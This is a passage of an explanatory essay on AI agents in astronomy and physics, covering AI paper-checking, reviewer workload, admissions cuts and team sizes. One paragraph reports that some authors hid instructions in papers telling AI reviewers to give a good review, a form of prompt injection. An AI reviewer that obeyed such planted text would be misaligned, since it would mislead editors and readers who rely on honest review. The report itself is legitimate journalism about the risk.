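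His sample is small but useful, because he chose papers he could judge and verified each accusation before publishing it. Andreas Karch can also judge the results of his daily check, because it covers his own old physics papers.

Earlier AI checkers were far less reliable. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025) tested models on papers with known errors. The best model found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same errors twice. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker based on GPT-5 for *To Err Is Human* (December 2025). It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 machine-learning papers, and human experts agreed with 83.2% of the reported mistakes they reviewed.

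If Handmer's list were equally accurate, about 146 of the 872 reported errors would be false alarms, and people would have to check them all to find out which. The Black Spatula Project, an earlier effort to find errors with AI, had a false-alarm rate of about 10%. According to press coverage quoted in lennxa's *ai checks papers for errors*, the project could analyse a paper at a cost of between 15 cents and a few dollars, but its biggest bottleneck was finding experts to check the reported errors.

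The newest models miss few errors on some tests. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well AI finds errors in papers that evaluate government policies. Early reasoning models found around 30%. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models found five out of six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found 99%. The cheapest way to find half the errors now costs about a ninetieth of what it did a year ago.

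The 99% applies to papers with a single error and doesn't measure false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied with an older model. Policy evaluations also use fairly standard methods, so they may be easier to check than a new theory of dark matter. Still, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that agents are finding errors in reference databases and in decades-old papers. A wrong database entry can spread to every paper that uses it, so correcting it could keep many people from repeating the mistake.

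### More papers for the same referees

AI makes it much quicker to write something than to check it. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado told Sokol that he and Claude had produced a general relativity textbook, with problems and figures, in about two hours. He was then checking it for errors, which would surely take far longer. At the New York University talk that annoyed David Hogg's student in 2025, an agent system called Denario produced whole papers on a screen behind the speaker. Some were obviously silly, but others were plausible enough that a referee would have had to read them.

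Sabine Hossenfelder predicted a flood of mediocre papers. The 30% rise in high-energy theory papers on arXiv fits her prediction in quantity, though some of the extra papers may be good. At the American Astronomical Society's journals, much of the growth in submissions from established astronomers had levelled off by June, but submissions from outside the known community were still increasing. Editors there have traditionally sent every author personal feedback, which gets harder as more papers arrive from people they don't know.

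With 30% more papers and the same number of referees, each referee has to spend 30% more time reviewing or about a quarter less time on each paper. A journal could also reject more papers without review, but then its editors have to read them. Science's *AI in scientific publishing* (2026) describes the effect in its subtitle as "slower, worse, and more expensive". Publishers were already fighting paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers. Banks's *How scientific publishers are fighting back against fraudulent papermills* (2026) lists the growth of AI as another problem.

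More made-up references are getting past reviewers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a paper that didn't exist. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 did. That is still only 0.4% of papers, but anyone can look up a reference in a minute. If authors and referees skip that, they may also skip harder checks, which makes Natalie Hogg's prediction of growing distrust more plausible.

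AI could do such routine checks, but authors have already tried to exploit AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that some published papers contain instructions to AI reviewers. This is another form of prompt injection, and it works only if a referee gives the paper to an LLM. The same page reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 new mathematics preprints because of errors, less than a day after posting them. That is a low rate, but a day is not long to look for mistakes in so many papers.

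Referees would be spared some of this work if researchers checked their papers before posting them, and mathematicians have begun to do so. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model first. He also reports the results of using AI to look for counterexamples to claims in arXiv mathematics papers.

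| Result of the search | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Clear meaning, but wrong as literally written | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last figure is based on only two papers, so the size of that fall is uncertain. The rise in papers with no counterexample is too large to be chance, though the newer papers may have covered easier subjects. If AI checks caused the improvement, the tools that help produce more papers are also making some of them better before a referee sees them.

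Astronomers can use AI in the same way to catch wrong units, faulty algebra and missing references. A counterexample settles an argument in mathematics, but astronomers rarely have such decisive evidence. When they disagree about which calibration to trust, someone like Torrey still has to read the paper.

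## Which scientific jobs are most exposed?

According to Kipping, graduate students and other young researchers have the most to fear from AI, and tenured professors have the least. Specialists who join a project for one technical skill come in between, although *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* doesn't rank them explicitly. It predicts that other scientists will stop inviting them to join projects.

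This order depends more on how easily an institution can do without someone than on whose work an agent does best. The lead professor's 90% estimate was about his own job, which is probably among the safest in science. A department that wants fewer students can make fewer offers. A postdoc's contract runs out after a few years, and a project leader can choose not to invite the specialist, but removing a tenured professor is much harder.

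*The Forbidden Fruit* goes too far in claiming that a university would have to dissolve itself to dismiss tenured professors. In *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions*, a survey for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Mulvey and Owens (2026) quote a department chair whose university had declared a financial crisis. The chair warned that the cuts might affect faculty as well as teaching assistants. A department can also choose not to replace a tenured professor who retires. If AI does reduce the number of jobs in astronomy, departments will probably make fewer job offers before they dismiss anyone.

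### A student or a subscription?

*The Forbidden Fruit* says a PhD student costs about $100,000 a year, including salary, health insurance and tuition, while an AI subscription costs $20 a month. That is $240 a year, so the student costs roughly 400 times as much. At $300 a month, closer to what the lead professor reportedly spent, the student costs about 28 times as much.

Neither figure counts the professor's time. Matthew Schwartz spent more than 50 hours supervising Claude on a paper that he thought might take a graduate student two years. A student who met him for an hour a week would have used about 100 hours over those two years. If an hour of his time costs $100, the two options compare like this:

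| Cost of one paper | Student, two years | Claude, two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Student or subscription | $200,000 | $150 |
| Professor's time | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $210,000 | $5,150 |

The student's paper costs about 41 times as much as Claude's. Nearly all the cost of Claude's paper is Schwartz's time, so a cheaper subscription would make almost no difference. A professor who is short of time but not money would gain much less, because he could supervise only about twice as many papers with Claude as with students. Newer models probably need less supervision than the one Schwartz used, which would increase Claude's advantage.

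The $100,000 also pays for things that a subscription doesn't provide. One is a trained scientist after five or six years. Another is teaching, and in some departments the number of teaching posts determines how many students there are. Brian Saam, who chairs physics and astronomy at Washington State University, said in KNKX's *Astronomy programs limit graduate spots amid federal funding uncertainty* (2025) that his department had fewer teaching-assistant posts to offer new students, and that students do most of the important work for experimental scientists in astronomy. An agent can't align a spectrograph, so the students most at risk are those who only calculate or analyse data.

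### "Better than a graduate student"

David Hogg is uncomfortable when colleagues say that an LLM does some task "better than a graduate student". They usually mean tasks such as writing code, reading the literature and making graphs, which PhD students should be doing because that is how they learn. The most generous comparison he can think of is with a calculator, which does long division better than a seventh grader. But seventh graders have little reason to do long division except to learn the idea, so it is no loss that a calculator does it better.

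The speaker at New York University who told graduate students that science no longer needed them also asked why anyone should wait months for a student when an AI could answer within an hour. Matthew Daunt, a student in the audience, told Hogg "I'm not cattle" when they met right afterwards, according to Sokol.

Hogg knows that funders pay for results, and he suspects that the usual grant proposal may be unethical because it promises results from the students it pays for. But he also objects to wasting public money, which was one of his reasons for rejecting a ban on LLMs. If a grant is for measuring the masses of 1,000 galaxies and an agent can do it for a fraction of the price, hiring a student needs some other justification.

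Hogg writes in his paper that very few of his PhD students become research astrophysicists, and that most astrophysics graduates go into technology, finance, engineering and similar work. He also reports that Germany's Max Planck Society supports astrophysics explicitly because it trains a technical workforce. A funder with that aim gains nothing by replacing students with agents, at least while employers still want people who can program and build models.

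Funders could also stop making students compete with agents on price by paying for students through fellowships and for measurements through project grants, and letting each team decide how to make the measurements. Students would then choose tasks for what they could learn from them, even if Claude could finish the work sooner.

### Where senior scientists come from

In his episode, Kipping raised the question of why anyone would spend five years training a scientist if, by the end, there may be no scientists in the usual sense. *The Forbidden Fruit* quotes him as saying, "I'm not endorsing this, but I can imagine someone saying it."

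Anyone who acted on that thought would not know for years whether it was a mistake. If every astronomy department stopped admitting students in 2026, those already enrolled would keep finishing until about 2031 and then spend several years as postdocs. Universities might not run short of candidates for permanent posts until the mid-2030s. If agents still needed expert supervisors by then, training new supervisors would take another decade. A single department could avoid the problem by hiring people trained elsewhere, but only if other departments kept training them.

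A smaller cut would be less dangerous, because few students stay in research. If 100 new PhDs compete for 20 permanent posts, halving the number of PhDs still leaves 50 candidates. Departments would lose some excellent astronomers, since nobody can reliably pick the best 20 before they start their PhDs, but the field would continue.

It could also run short of good supervisors if it trained as many students as ever but they learned less. Rafael Martínez-Galarza told Sokol that he was in a "sweet spot" because he had learned to code and to supervise students before AI arrived. He can use the tools without trusting them blindly. One graduate student at the same centre said that Schwartz's experiment implied everyone in the office was obsolete until their third year, but doubted that this was true. Even if it were, students would still need those first two years of training to reach the point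 where they outperform AI.

Pattison reports that Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician at Harvard, expects the standard for a PhD to rise. Brenner thinks students will no longer earn one for a boring project that a machine can do faster, and will have to pursue questions that matter. But supervisors have good reasons to start students on modest projects, where they can tell whether the student has done the work correctly. Departments could keep them as unpublished exercises, though by Hogg's definition these wouldn't count as doing astrophysics.

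Douglas Finkbeiner, a Harvard astronomer on leave to work at Anthropic, is more hopeful. He says that every answer raises three more questions, so science may need "more people, not fewer". He may be right about the questions, but scientists would still need funding to work on them.

### From technical brilliance to management

According to *The Forbidden Fruit*, physics used to reward people who could solve differential equations in their heads and write complicated simulations. It claims that AI has removed those advantages, and that the scientists who do well now are good managers, who divide up problems and set up the prompts, rules and chains of agents that do the work.

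Suppose a student wants to know whether a planet orbiting two stars could keep a moon. Ten years ago, she would have spent months writing a program to follow the orbits. Now she might have one agent collect the masses and distances of known systems, another write the program and a third check it for mistakes. She would then test the program on a single planet orbiting a single star, a problem astronomers solved centuries ago.

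Most of this is management, but she needs to know some physics to think of the last step and recognise a wrong orbit. Technical skill has therefore become much less valuable for producing results, though it keeps much of its value for checking them. The change should still help a well-organised student of average mathematical ability and hurt a brilliant one who hates giving instructions. It also favours professors, who have spent years dividing up problems for other people, over students who have never supervised anyone.

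This makes it harder for departments to decide whom to admit. Skill in mathematics and coding may matter less by the time students graduate, but patience with agents is hard to judge from an application.

The lead professor used AI to help screen applicants, though not to make the decisions, and reportedly found it faster, more accurate and more reliable than anything he had done before. He could easily tell that it was faster, but he couldn't yet know whether it was more accurate, because the people he chose had not had time to succeed or fail, and he would probably never learn how the people he rejected would have done. Perhaps he meant that the AI's assessments matched his own when he read the files himself, in which case they may also have shared his errors.

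He could test it on old applications by giving an AI the files of everyone admitted in 2012, without their names or later careers, and comparing its ranking with what became of them. This would be better evidence than his impression, though it would leave out everyone he had turned down, and a model might recognise a well-known astronomer from her student project.

The more applications a university receives, the more tempting it is to screen them with AI. Washington State University had 1,894 applicants for its PhD programmes across all subjects in 2023 and made 456 offers, KNKX reports. In 2025, it had 2,434 applicants and made 362 offers, so the number of applicants per offer rose from about four to nearly seven.

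### The colleague who does one thing

Small collaborations often form because someone lacks a skill. An astronomer studying a planet's orbit might invite one colleague who has telescope time and another who can do a difficult statistical fit. The fit may take two days, but explaining the problem and waiting for comments can take weeks. If Claude can do the fit in ten minutes, she will probably keep the colleague with the telescope time and do without the statistician.

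*The Forbidden Fruit* predicts that such teams will shrink to two or three people, each irreplaceable. Kipping already publishes some papers alone, which is unusual in his field, and expects single-author papers to become more common. Without the statistician, though, the astronomer in the example would also lose a reader of the draft who might have noticed a mistake unrelated to the fit.

Something like this may have begun. In *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, Alsudais (2026) found that the share of arXiv papers with one author fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024. It then rose to 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.1% a year earlier. In physics, the share barely changed in 2025 and rose by about two percentage points in early 2026.

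Alsudais did not test whether AI caused the rise in single-author papers. Some of the new single authors may be outsiders who never had collaborators. The number of papers with several authors also grew, by 16.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The share of single-author papers rose because their number grew faster, by 44%.

Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, found that the long decline of single-author papers slowed or stopped in most of the 26 fields studied after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The change appeared even among researchers who had previously published only with others. They kept to subjects close to their earlier joint work but covered a narrower range, as one would expect if AI had replaced some of their co-authors' help. Physics and astronomy showed no rebound, and Matsui suggests that this is because so much of their research depends on large instruments.

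The two studies are fairly consistent, because Matsui's data end in 2025 and the rise in single-author physics papers came in 2026, when agents were in wider use. That would mean physics was affected late rather than not at all. Later figures will be harder to interpret, because arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions a month since October.

Help with English is one skill that AI can replace. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examined papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. When the first author was not a native English speaker, the average team shrank from 6.54 people in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025, while other teams stayed the same size. The odds that a team with a non-native first author included a native speaker were 36% lower in 2025 than in 2019. Political and financial obstacles to international collaboration may explain part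 of the fall.

There is also some evidence that junior scientists lose their places first. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 31% fewer junior scientists than other teams, but only 11% fewer established ones. However, most of the AI they studied predates agents, and a team that analyses existing data may need fewer people than one that runs a laboratory, whether or not it uses AI.

*Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) points out that AI could also have the opposite effect, strengthening teams that already have skilled people and money. It cites evidence that AI-related resources have moved towards larger teams. An astronomer with a supercomputer and ten experts may have more use for agents than one working alone.

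### Admissions and jobs in 2026

The number of places for young physicists in the United States has fallen, as one would expect from Kipping's account. But the people making the cuts mostly give other reasons.

| What changed | By how much | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| First-year physics graduate students, autumn 2025 | Down 8% | Federal funding and visas |
| American students among them | Down 5% | Federal funding |
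| International students among them | Down 11% | Federal funding and visas |
| New astronomy graduate students at the University of Washington, 2026–27 | None admitted | Federal funding |
| Federal employees in the physical sciences, 2024 to 2025 | Down 12% | Government staff cuts |

Mulvey and Owens report that the 8% fall in student numbers was the largest since 1994, excluding the pandemic year of 2020. In April 2025, AIP had forecast a drop of about 13%, according to APS News (2026). KNKX describes a survey for the American Astronomical Society that found dozens of astronomy programmes shrinking or cancelling admissions for 2026. The figure for federal employees comes from APS News' *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026), which notes that their number had fallen by only 8% between 1998 and 2024.

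A PhD takes five or six years, so a department has to promise money it may not receive. AAU, an association of leading research universities, says some universities now let departments admit students only if the departments know they have enough research funding to support those students. Universities can cut admissions for this reason without believing that an agent can do a student's work.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the first cuts. Departments chose their 2025 students early that year, when coding agents were only starting to appear. The University of Washington had suspended astronomy admissions by the autumn of 2025, months before the Princeton meeting.

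For autumn 2026, 55% of the programmes AIP surveyed made fewer offers to international students, while offers to Americans rose about as often as they fell. Visa problems can explain that difference, but AI can't, because an agent could replace an American student as easily as a foreign one. Axios' *The shrinking future of Ph.D.s* (2025) reports that Harvard cut PhD places by 75% in the sciences and by 60% in the humanities, where students rarely work on a professor's grant. It also quotes Julie Posselt, a higher education researcher at the University of Southern California, as saying that the trend began before the Trump administration.

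None of this rules out a smaller effect from AI. AI was not a main theme in the department chairs' comments, but the survey was about funding and visas, so a chair who took one fewer student because of Claude might not have mentioned it. Funding cuts and AI may also work together. A professor who loses a grant may be unable to afford a student but still able to afford an AI subscription. If he manages without the student, he may not ask for one when the money returns.

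The available data can't separate these effects. They are even less useful for postdocs and professors, because the AIP survey counted only students and there is no comparable count of astronomy hiring for 2026. Researchers could learn more by comparing the United States with countries that have not cut science funding, or by comparing groups that analyse data with groups that build instruments. Most American departments expect to make about as many offers for 2027 as they did for 2026. If grants and visas recover after that but student places don't, AI will become a much more likely explanation.
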